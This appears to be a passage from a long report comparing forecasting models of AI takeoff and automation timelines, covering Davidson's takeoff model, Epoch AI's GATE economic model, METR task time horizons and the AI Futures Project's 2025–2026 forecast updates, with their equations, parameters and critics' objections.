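The difficulty of automating part of a job also narrows the gap. Suppose all work consists of 100 small tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and firms can't hand over part of a job until AI can do 80 of that job's tasks. As AI learns the tasks one by one, it automates almost no work for a long time, then takes over nearly all jobs at about the same time.

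In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an invited reviewer objects to how Davidson combined this evidence. The reviewer argues that the gap runs from the valuable tasks that are easiest for AI to the ones that are hardest, so progress within one field, such as from amateur to champion at Go, has little to do with it. Evidence from brains gives at best a lower limit, because it leaves out the differences between tasks. The reviewer also argues that Davidson should use the largest of several lower limits instead of averaging them. That would push the estimate above four orders of magnitude, and possibly past eight if the extra compute for training systems like AlphaStar is added to the spread among language tasks.

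I find the arithmetic in this objection convincing. Davidson acknowledged that the brain comparisons underestimate the gap, and he varied his estimate with the compute requirement, from two or three orders of magnitude if full automation takes 10^30 FLOP to five or six if it takes 10^38 or more. But he still took an average. The argument about partial jobs points to the opposite conclusion, but its strength depends on how fast firms can reorganise, which evidence on compute can't settle.

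### Results that look backwards

If the requirement for full automation stays at 10^36 FLOP, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation forward. People do most of the research themselves until AI can automate 20% of tasks. Widening the gap from 100 to a million lowers the compute needed for that from 10^34 to 10^30 FLOP, so AI starts helping much earlier. The reviewer's correction would therefore lengthen takeoff and make the forecast date earlier.

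If a forecaster learns that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, but learns nothing new about the easier ones, the requirement for 20% automation stays at 10^32 FLOP and the gap widens from 10^4 to 10^7. In the model, investors then wake up about two and a half years sooner, a result that is harder to accept.

This happens because the code uses the seventh root of the gap as the unit for spacing every level of automation, including those below 20%. A wider gap therefore stretches the whole curve and lowers the compute requirements for the lowest levels. Critics have proposed setting the requirements for the lower levels as fixed fractions of the 20% requirement instead. The table compares the two rules, in FLOP.

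| Share of tasks automated | Best guess | Harder full automation, original rule | Harder full automation, critics' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (upper limit) | 10^30 | 10^28.5 | 10^30 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |

Under the original rule, reaching the 6% automation that prompts investors to act takes about a tenth as much compute as before. Effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, so it grows tenfold in two and a half years, which matches the shift in the simulation. Under the critics' rule, the early milestones do not move, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

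Davidson's defence is that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% mark, they are probably bunched below it too. This is reasonable if the forecaster has learned something about how much tasks vary in general, but not if the new evidence concerns only the hardest tasks. The best-guess curve also conflicts with his stated view that the climb from about 1% to 20% should be at least roughly as long as the climb from 20% to 100%. In the curve, the first climb takes about two orders of magnitude of compute and the second takes four.

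The critics also doubt the model's implication that a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. That holds if only the gap changes, but whatever widens the gap in reality may change other inputs too. For example, if some tasks are especially hard to automate, they probably also hold back research more, so ρ should be lower. At ρ = −1.25, automating half of all research tasks can multiply progress by at most 3.5 instead of 8. With that ρ, a gap of 10^7, and no option to make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think longer, the model gives a slower takeoff and later full automation.

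### Algorithms, delays and new tasks

The model treats better software as a fixed multiplier on compute, but the reviewer points to evidence that the multiplier grows with scale. In a comparison of transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM networks, the advantage of transformers grew with compute to the power of 0.18. At that rate, the advantage is about 150 times larger for a run of 10^36 FLOP than for one of 10^24. Three such advances on the way to full automation would add a factor of several million, which the model would leave out.

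Some advances do not resemble a multiplier. The reviewer would not have been shocked if a new trick in the style of chain-of-thought reasoning had taken AI to full automation within a few years. Such jumps have since happened with reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 far outscored GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, although it was nowhere near full automation. Davidson gave only about a 6% chance to a jump around the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

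Delays in putting AI to use would lengthen takeoff, but the model assumes that AI starts doing a task as soon as it can. Davidson expects these delays to be short in AI research, where there are no customers to win over and few regulations, and he lengthened his estimate of takeoff by about 30% to allow for them. The reviewer objects that progress can only keep accelerating if the delay between an advance and its use shrinks towards zero, and thinks Davidson should either argue that it will or put the delay into the model.

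New kinds of work are a further difficulty, because the model ends with AI that can do every cognitive task of 2020, and by then people may have moved to tasks that did not exist in 2020. Davidson suggests lowering ρ and raising the compute requirement to cover the new tasks. Critics reply that the requirement would then depend on the date of full automation, which the model is supposed to predict.

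### Wake-up and the spending assumption

Scott Alexander reviewed the model in 2023 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He counted 16 main parameters and about 50 more, and worried that forecasters with so many settings adjust them until the answer looks sensible. The median of 2043 matched what people expected at the time. He trusted the three-year takeoff more, because there was no conventional answer for it to match. When he varied the settings in the interactive version, most changes moved the date without removing the acceleration. The acceleration disappeared only when he assumed that extra researchers add almost nothing, assumed that the tasks AI can't do hold back nearly everything, or chose the conservative preset for all the settings.

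The assumption that has held up worst concerns wake-up, when AI reaches 6% of tasks and the model switches spending from one growth rate to another. The model placed this around 2034. Alexander already thought in 2023 that this was much too late, and that investors would be convinced gradually instead of all at once. Davidson had described his treatment of investment as makeshift. The model does not calculate whether a bigger training run would pay for itself, whereas *GATE* (2025) includes an investor who chooses how much to spend.

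## Economic models in which automation pays for more compute

An economist would forecast AI spending from the returns companies expect, rather than by extending its past growth. Spending should therefore rise when AI starts taking over paid work and fall when returns disappoint. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the pay of all the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year, and the owners of AI that could do every job would collect much of it. Bringing full automation forward by one year could then be worth trillions of dollars, and an investor who was certain of this would spend heavily long before AI earned much.

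Davidson's Full Takeoff Model leaves out this reasoning and moves spending between preset growth rates. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, includes an investor who chooses how much to spend. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates a quantity instead of taking it as given. In each simulated year, the investor buys chips and pays for research to increase effective compute. This lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and the investor decides how much of that output to put back into AI.

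### What investment buys

Research makes chips and software more efficient. For software, GATE uses

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ

where S is software efficiency, R is yearly research spending and θ is a constant fitted to recent growth. The exponent λ is below 1, so doubling the spending less than doubles progress, and φ makes each gain harder to find than the last. The factor Λ shrinks from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches a ceiling. Hardware follows the same equation with its own constants.

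If research spending grows steadily and efficiency is far from its ceiling, efficiency grows λ/φ times as fast as spending. Epoch AI's online documentation gives this ratio as 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, and lists it among the parameters that matter most. The constants in *GATE* imply 0.44 and 1.8, because the paper lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14 to convert from researchers to dollars but calculates φ from the old value. At a ratio of 0.44, software efficiency would grow less than half as fast as research spending.

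Buying chips quickly costs extra, because factories take years to build. To add a fraction x to the existing stock Q in one year, the investor pays

cost = Q / (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1)

where H is the computing capacity a dollar normally buys. By default χ is 4 and a is 2 years. Adding 10% to the stock costs 1.3 times the normal price, and doubling it within a year costs ten times the normal price. World AI computing capacity has more than tripled each year since 2022 while the price of a FLOP kept falling, so the formula looks too steep for the start of a build-up, when chipmakers can still switch existing factories to AI chips. The investor must also replace the 30% of chips that wear out each year.

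### From compute to automated tasks

The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the largest training run. In *GATE* it is

share = 10% + 90% × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

where C is effective training compute, T is the amount needed for full automation and C₀ is the point at which the share starts to rise. People often describe this curve as a sigmoid, or S-shape, but it consists of a flat stretch, a straight line on a logarithmic scale and another flat stretch. The default T is 10^36.5 FLOP, and C₀ works out at about 10^30.6.

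Models can also make up for a smaller training run by working longer on each task. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to run a model counts as a tenfold increase in training compute, but this can replace at most a factor of about 300 in training compute. A training run of 10^34 effective FLOP is therefore enough for full automation. The share of tasks automated starts rising at about 10^28, which is only 230 times the 5 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI took as the largest run at the start of 2025.

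GATE takes T, its compute requirement, from Cotra's report, which estimated it for the algorithms of 2020. GATE counts effective compute from 2025, and its paper mentions no adjustment for the five years of algorithmic progress in between. If none was made, the requirement would be about 100 times too high, even at the older estimate of 2.5-fold progress a year.

Once AI can do a task, developers can run many copies of it, which GATE counts as digital workers. Each needs 10^15 FLOP a year to do the easiest task and 10^24 to do the hardest. Epoch AI assumes that 10^28 FLOP a year was available for running AI in early 2025, which could replace only about 10,000 people on the hardest task.

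### From automated tasks to output

GATE uses the formula from Davidson's model to combine the human and digital workers on all tasks into W, the economy's total effective labour. World output is then

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is capital such as buildings and machines, and A is a constant. Economists call A total factor productivity, and in most growth models it rises as technology improves. GATE keeps it fixed, so AI never invents anything that makes the rest of the economy more productive.

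The default ρ is −0.65, against Davidson's −0.5, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output slightly more. Economists call this drag a Baumol effect. If AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and the displaced workers all move to the other half, effective labour rises 5.8-fold, and output rises 3.1-fold if capital stays the same. If the displaced workers cannot move, output only doubles.

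### The investor's choice

GATE's investor is a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who runs the whole economy for the benefit of an average household. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training and running AI. The aim is to maximise

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

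where c is consumption per person, g is population growth and β is the rate at which the household discounts the future. The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. At the default of 1.45, a household that becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar about a third as much. This works against investment, since people who expect to be very rich later have less reason to save now.

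No formula gives the best plan, so a computer starts with a guess and improves it step by step. The plan covers 160 years, but the reported results cover only the first 80. The table lists the main settings in *GATE*.

| Parameter | Default | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation (T) | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Distance from C₀ to T, as a share of the distance from the largest 2025 run to T | 55% | 40% to 80% |
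| Tasks already automated in 2025 | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Steepness of chip costs (χ) | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Ceiling on software efficiency, compared with 2025 | 10,000× | 50× to 10^8× |
| Yearly discount rate (β) | 5% | 3% to 7% |
| Loss of value of extra consumption (η) | 1.45 | 1 to 6 |

### What the default settings give

Potlogea and Ho report that with these settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. World output then grows 23% in 2027. Growth can pass 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, but explosive growth, which economists usually define as 30% a year, requires AI to do 50% to 70% of them.

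Full automation comes later. Economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) give the default date as 2035 or 2040 in their podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. When Epoch AI released *GATE*, it said only that the world could automate most tasks within two decades, even on conservative assumptions.

A simple extrapolation would reach full automation sooner than GATE does. Going from 5 × 10^25 to 10^34 FLOP is a 200-million-fold increase, which effective compute would achieve in about eight years, by early 2033, at the 10.5-fold yearly growth used earlier in the report. GATE is slower despite its enormous investment, largely because it assumes slower algorithmic progress. Its software efficiency starts out growing about 1.7-fold a year, whereas Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 that efficiency in language models grows about 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months. Epoch AI chose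 the slower rate because it expects progress towards automating all tasks to lag behind progress on narrow benchmarks. At 2.8-fold a year, software would reach GATE's default ceiling in just under nine years.

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They point out that only about a quarter of work can be done remotely, and that the machines to do the rest could not exist by then. Potlogea and Ho also consider growth that fast extremely unlikely. They use GATE to study how AI and growth affect each other, and do not rely on its numbers for particular years.

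The two economists also looked for settings that would avoid a sharp acceleration and found none. Even with their most pessimistic inputs, growth reached 10% in 2030, partly because T and C₀ are linked. Raising T from 10^36.5 to its maximum of 10^41 raises C₀ by only two orders of magnitude, so AI starts automating work not much later even though the last tasks become 30,000 times harder.

### Adding frictions

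Epoch AI built three optional frictions into GATE to make its results less extreme. The first accounts for spillovers. A company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit because competitors learn from it, so this friction divides the planner's estimate of what research achieves by a chosen factor. When Potlogea and Ho set the factor to 10, the model's AI investment in 2025 barely changed, probably because the factor applies only to research, while most of the money goes into chips and the factories that make them.

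Investor uncertainty has a bigger effect. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assign a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it would reach all of them. Together with the spillover factor, this cut investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%. The doubt disappears once AI automates more than 30% of tasks, because in GATE the true limit is always the highest one the planner considered possible.

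The third friction prevents workers who lose their tasks from moving to others. With all three frictions included, growth is 12% when AI does 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho take this as a sign that explosive growth is possible in more situations than they had thought. The result is less robust than it looks, because none of the frictions changes the assumption that enough compute will automate everything. The planner is uncertain about the final share of tasks automated, but knows exactly how much compute full automation takes. This amount, T, has an allowed range of eight orders of magnitude. A planner who thought T might be 10^41 would have much less reason to spend $25 trillion in 2025.

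### The optimal investment and the actual one

Actual spending was far lower than GATE's optimum. *GATE* puts the major AI firms' capital spending at about $50 billion a quarter in 2024, or $200 billion for the year. Epoch AI later counted $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about $625 billion a year. Spending in 2025 was between these annual figures, so GATE's optimum was 40 to 125 times actual spending. With the spillover and uncertainty settings, the optimum was still 25 to 80 times actual spending.

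Epoch AI's forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 implies that spending grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that pace, real spending would reach $25 trillion around 2034.

Extra spending on compute has diminishing returns in GATE. Starting from a stock of 10^28 FLOP a year, its cost formula implies that $200 billion adds about 130% to the stock in a year, while $25 trillion adds about 540%. Spending 125 times as much therefore adds only about four times as much compute. The planner accepts these prices because the reward is so large and certain.

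Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little, though they would weigh this against the harm AI can do. They suggest other explanations for the gap, including fear of regulation or special taxes, the unknown cost of robots for physical work, and investors' reluctance to believe in big changes. They could not tell which mattered most, and they allow that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see. That last possibility deserves the most weight, because GATE's figure for 2025 is what an all-powerful investor with perfect foresight would spend. No company could collect the gains of the whole world economy, and none knows how much compute full automation will take, so the figure is a poor forecast of what companies will do.

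### One investor for the whole world

Epoch AI asked the economist Ben Golub to review the model. He praised its treatment of technology, especially that better software improves every chip already installed while better hardware improves only new ones. The model follows a planner's choices because Epoch AI did not want to make arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. Golub explained that a planner's choices match those of a market if the market is complete and nobody's decisions affect others without payment, but AI research does not meet these conditions. Its benefits spill over to competitors, which leads companies to invest too little. Companies may also overinvest in a race for a monopoly, and they do not pay for the risks they create, such as losing control of weapons. Golub recommended adding taxes and subsidies to see how they would change the path, and Epoch AI says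 a version with markets is a priority for later work.

Benzell and Fradkin raise a problem that affects the date more directly. The model assumes a single planner who never duplicates work, but several leading labs train similar models. Benzell would divide the training compute by five, though he notes that this might delay automation by only a year because compute grows quickly.

Benzell's main complaint is about saving. Full automation would shift the roughly two-thirds of income that now goes to workers to the owners of capital, who may save a very different share of it, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. A model with a single average household can't represent either effect. He had advised Epoch AI to let users set the saving rate by hand. That would be easier to understand, but it would remove GATE's main addition to earlier models, which is that investment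 responds to expected returns.

### One number for all tasks

The model uses a single ρ for every pair of tasks. Benzell and Fradkin think it absurd to assume that trimming hedges can replace driving a bus as easily as it can replace any other job. They suggest setting ρ lower than the default, because the few tasks that nothing can replace will limit growth. The default also has weak support, because Epoch AI took it from a review of studies on how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, not how easily one task replaces another.

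Golub doubts that ρ would stay constant. An AI that does routine work makes experienced staff more valuable, but a more capable one might manage or replace them. He thinks allowing for this could change GATE's main predictions. Epoch AI lists the fixed ρ among the model's limitations.

He also objects to describing digital workers as labour that an economy can accumulate, because the economy accumulates algorithms and chips, and a copy of a model exists only while it runs. Epoch AI replies that the description is a metaphor and that other ways of writing the model would give similar predictions. This disagreement has little effect on the predicted dates.

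### Criticism from people who expect faster change

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thinks the model is far too cautious. He argues that its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He notes that GATE leaves out the compute that labs use for experiments, which he believes is more than they use for training or for useful work.

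The equations support his criticism. Research in GATE depends on money, so AI speeds it up only by making the world richer. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI does the research itself, and software can improve rapidly before the wider economy changes. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE could produce such rapid software progress only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000% a year. A forecaster who expects AI to automate AI research first should therefore treat GATE's dates as too late.

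In GATE, training only serves to automate more tasks, so the compute devoted to it falls to zero once AI can do all of them. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because there may be valuable tasks that no human can do, and says the model is meant for the years before full automation. The flaw has little effect on the arrival date, but it makes the model's later growth figures unreliable.

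Potlogea and Ho see criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence. They find it equally hard to justify near-certainty that AI will cause explosive growth and near-certainty that it never will. GATE is stronger evidence against ruling out explosive growth than against treating it as nearly certain, since it shows that ordinary economic assumptions can lead to very fast growth. It can't be used to estimate how likely such growth is, because it assumes full automation from the start.

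### Other growth models and their dates

The GATE paper names two models that share its central assumption, that more compute lets AI do harder tasks. One is Davidson's, and the other is *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which studies what happens to output and wages as machines take over increasingly complex tasks. Its scenarios take the speed of automation as given, so they are useful for studying how full automation would affect wages but don't predict when it would happen.

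Of these models, only Davidson's comes with a forecast date. GATE produces a date for each set of inputs, but Epoch AI does not offer any of them as its forecast.

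## Models that tie compute growth to the length of tasks AI can do

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model start from Cotra's brain-based estimates of the compute requirement. Since 2025 some forecasters have instead estimated the requirement by extending a trend in what AI can already do. Most use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, horizons had grown steadily for six years, so a forecaster could extend the trend to estimate when they would reach a length that seemed enough to replace human programmers. If horizons depend on effective compute, that date changes whenever the growth of compute changes.

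### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

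success rate = σ(k × ln(h / t))

Here t is the length of the task, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues use for benchmark scores. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Both figures fit one curve if k is about 0.8, and that curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

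A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

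### The trend from 2019 to November 2026

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons doubled every 218 days, or about seven months. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. Eight doublings would raise that to 166 hours, a month of full-time work, so the trend would reach one-month tasks 4.8 years after o1, in late 2029.

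Growth then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the doubling time for 2024 and the first part of 2025. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task suite and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the new figures that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. METR's next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

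| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 218 days | 3.2× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10× |

At the latest rate, the length of tasks AI can do would grow from a 40-hour week to a working month in about seven months, so one-month tasks would arrive in mid-2027 instead of late 2029.

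The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting the people who failed a task raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such errors mostly cancel in the trend because they affect every model alike. An error that grows with task length would not cancel, and METR's data may contain one if it hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

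### What slower compute growth would do to horizons

METR's original paper expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, with extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how large the effect could be. They use four quantities: the 50% horizon Y, the training compute C, the compute E that a company spends on experiments, and the algorithmic multiplier A that turns training compute into effective compute. Two equations connect them:

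Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

F is an unknown function. The second equation has the same form as GATE's equation for software, but without the ceiling and with experimental compute in place of research spending and β in place of φ. It doesn't include researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute rather than labour limits algorithmic progress.

As in GATE, if experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing λ/β times as fast. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Then, with growth measured on a logarithmic scale,

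growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute. Both then grow as fast as the total, which gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (C + E)

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these equations, that can happen only if γ stayed constant, though in principle it could change as models get bigger. When γ is constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth.

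Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β as about 0.95 for OpenAI, so the multiplier γ × (1 + λ/β) is 0.89. If research compute grows fourfold a year, horizons double every 6.8 months, close to METR's first estimate. If it only doubles each year, they double every 13.6 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the constant γ on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute, so horizon against compute should form a straight line on logarithmic axes. One slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after correcting for how each developer split compute between model size and data. The evidence is limited because they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattens a little for the largest models.

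The forecast uses OpenAI's research compute since 2018, reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and extends it with the company's own spending plans. Under those plans, compute growth follows the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the years of slower growth. If γ shrinks as compute grows, as the flattening may indicate, the delays would be longer still, with a one-week horizon coming seven years late instead of two.

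Part of this forecast is already out of date, because AI has reached the one-week horizon and, at the current pace, will reach the one-month horizon before OpenAI's planned slowdown begins. The formula also can't explain that pace. It predicts that horizons will grow tenfold a year only if research compute grows about 13-fold, but compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic triples or quadruples each year, and cheaper chips raise the compute each dollar buys by a factor of perhaps 1.4. Something besides the quantity of compute must have sped up progress, and reinforcement learning and AI's help with research are the obvious candidates. Less compute would presumably still slow growth, but strict proportionality now looks doubtful, and so does the length of the predicted delays.

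Adding human researchers to the equations changes the result only slightly, so halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter much more, because their number and skill would grow with the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues assume this doesn't happen and say their forecast holds only until software progress starts to sustain itself.

### The AI Futures Model

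*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, includes the feedback that Whitfill and colleagues leave out and describes it in three stages, each with its own milestone.

The model's first stage estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive. To count as one, an AI running on 5% of a company's compute must do as much coding as the company's human programmers would do without AI. The model links horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time, then estimates how much effective compute would produce a horizon long enough for an Automated Coder. This is a compute requirement, like Davidson's 10^36 FLOP, but it comes from coding tests. The model bends METR's trend line because compute, money and staff may grow more slowly in future, AI already speeds up some research, and each doubling of the horizon may need less effective compute than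 the last.

After AI automates coding, someone still has to choose which experiments to run. The project calls skill at this "research taste," and the model's middle stage lasts until AI matches the best human researcher at it. The AI is then a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes automated, how fast it improves, and how much the faster coding helps a company that is short of compute for experiments.

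After that, AI improves itself by getting more out of each experiment through better research taste, which leads to AI with even better taste, while new ideas get harder to find. In the median case, taste alone can't keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Growing compute and better coding add to progress in every case.

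Davidson's feedback loop tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do, while this model tracks two skills. Its parameters are no better grounded than his. The project admits that only some are based on data and the rest are guesses. Each forecaster chose settings and then adjusted the result by judgement. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model predicted the Automated Coder in late 2030, but he moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. His 80% range was 2027 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's most bullish forecaster, got 2029 from the model and settled on 2030.

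### The April 2025 model and its critics

The project had published an earlier model alongside *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which automated coding leads to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

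The model's milestone was a superhuman coder, which is somewhat more demanding than an Automated Coder. Its median settings gave January 2027 if horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. With Lifland's median settings, the December 2025 model gives December 2031 for the same milestone.

Outside critics objected to the curve. In the thread that tdo started, a commenter pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line put 80% horizons at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. Growth that fast over four months was unrealistic. The project later found that slow growth in 80% horizons accounted for only about 0.6 years of the revision.

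The larger errors concerned AI's effect on research. The old model assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so AI that doubled research output would permanently double the pace of progress. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Fixing these errors made the predicted date about two years later. Adding experimental compute as an input, projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and updating the other parameters each added about a year.

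The corrected model was not necessarily more accurate than the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

### How the medians moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts got earlier in each update of 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

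By August the project had switched from relying mainly on time horizons to relying mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of spring 2028, close to his earlier estimate.

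A bigger revision came after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, and Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

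In August, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the project's forecasters expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They used several methods to reach the 2027 date.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
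| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software progress can sustain itself | 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

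The methods agree partly because several of them use the same evidence from Anthropic. The last result is the most fragile, because the filter keeps only simulations from the edge of the model's range, where several parameters are likely to be unusual at once. If the simulations must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later.

The evidence is hard to check. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. The forecasters published within days because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

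### Whether the trend is exponential or faster

None of the routes in the November update extends the horizon trend, so they avoid the disagreement that had dominated the earlier forecasts, over whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially. The argument for faster growth is that if AI will one day outperform people on tasks of any length, its horizon will become infinite at some date, and an exponential curve never becomes infinite. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 40 months in total.

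The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, the faster curve put the arrival of the Automated Coder in 2029, and the exponential curve put it in 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the exponential curve put it in 2030.

METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is weak evidence against a later upturn, because a curve that steepens late looks exponential until then. The recent growth looks more like an upturn, but Kokotajlo doubted that interpretation in December 2025 because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to reach infinity. He thought the cause was companies spending much more on reinforcement learning, which they could not keep increasing once it took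 up most of their training compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason, but the November 2026 update shows no slowdown yet.

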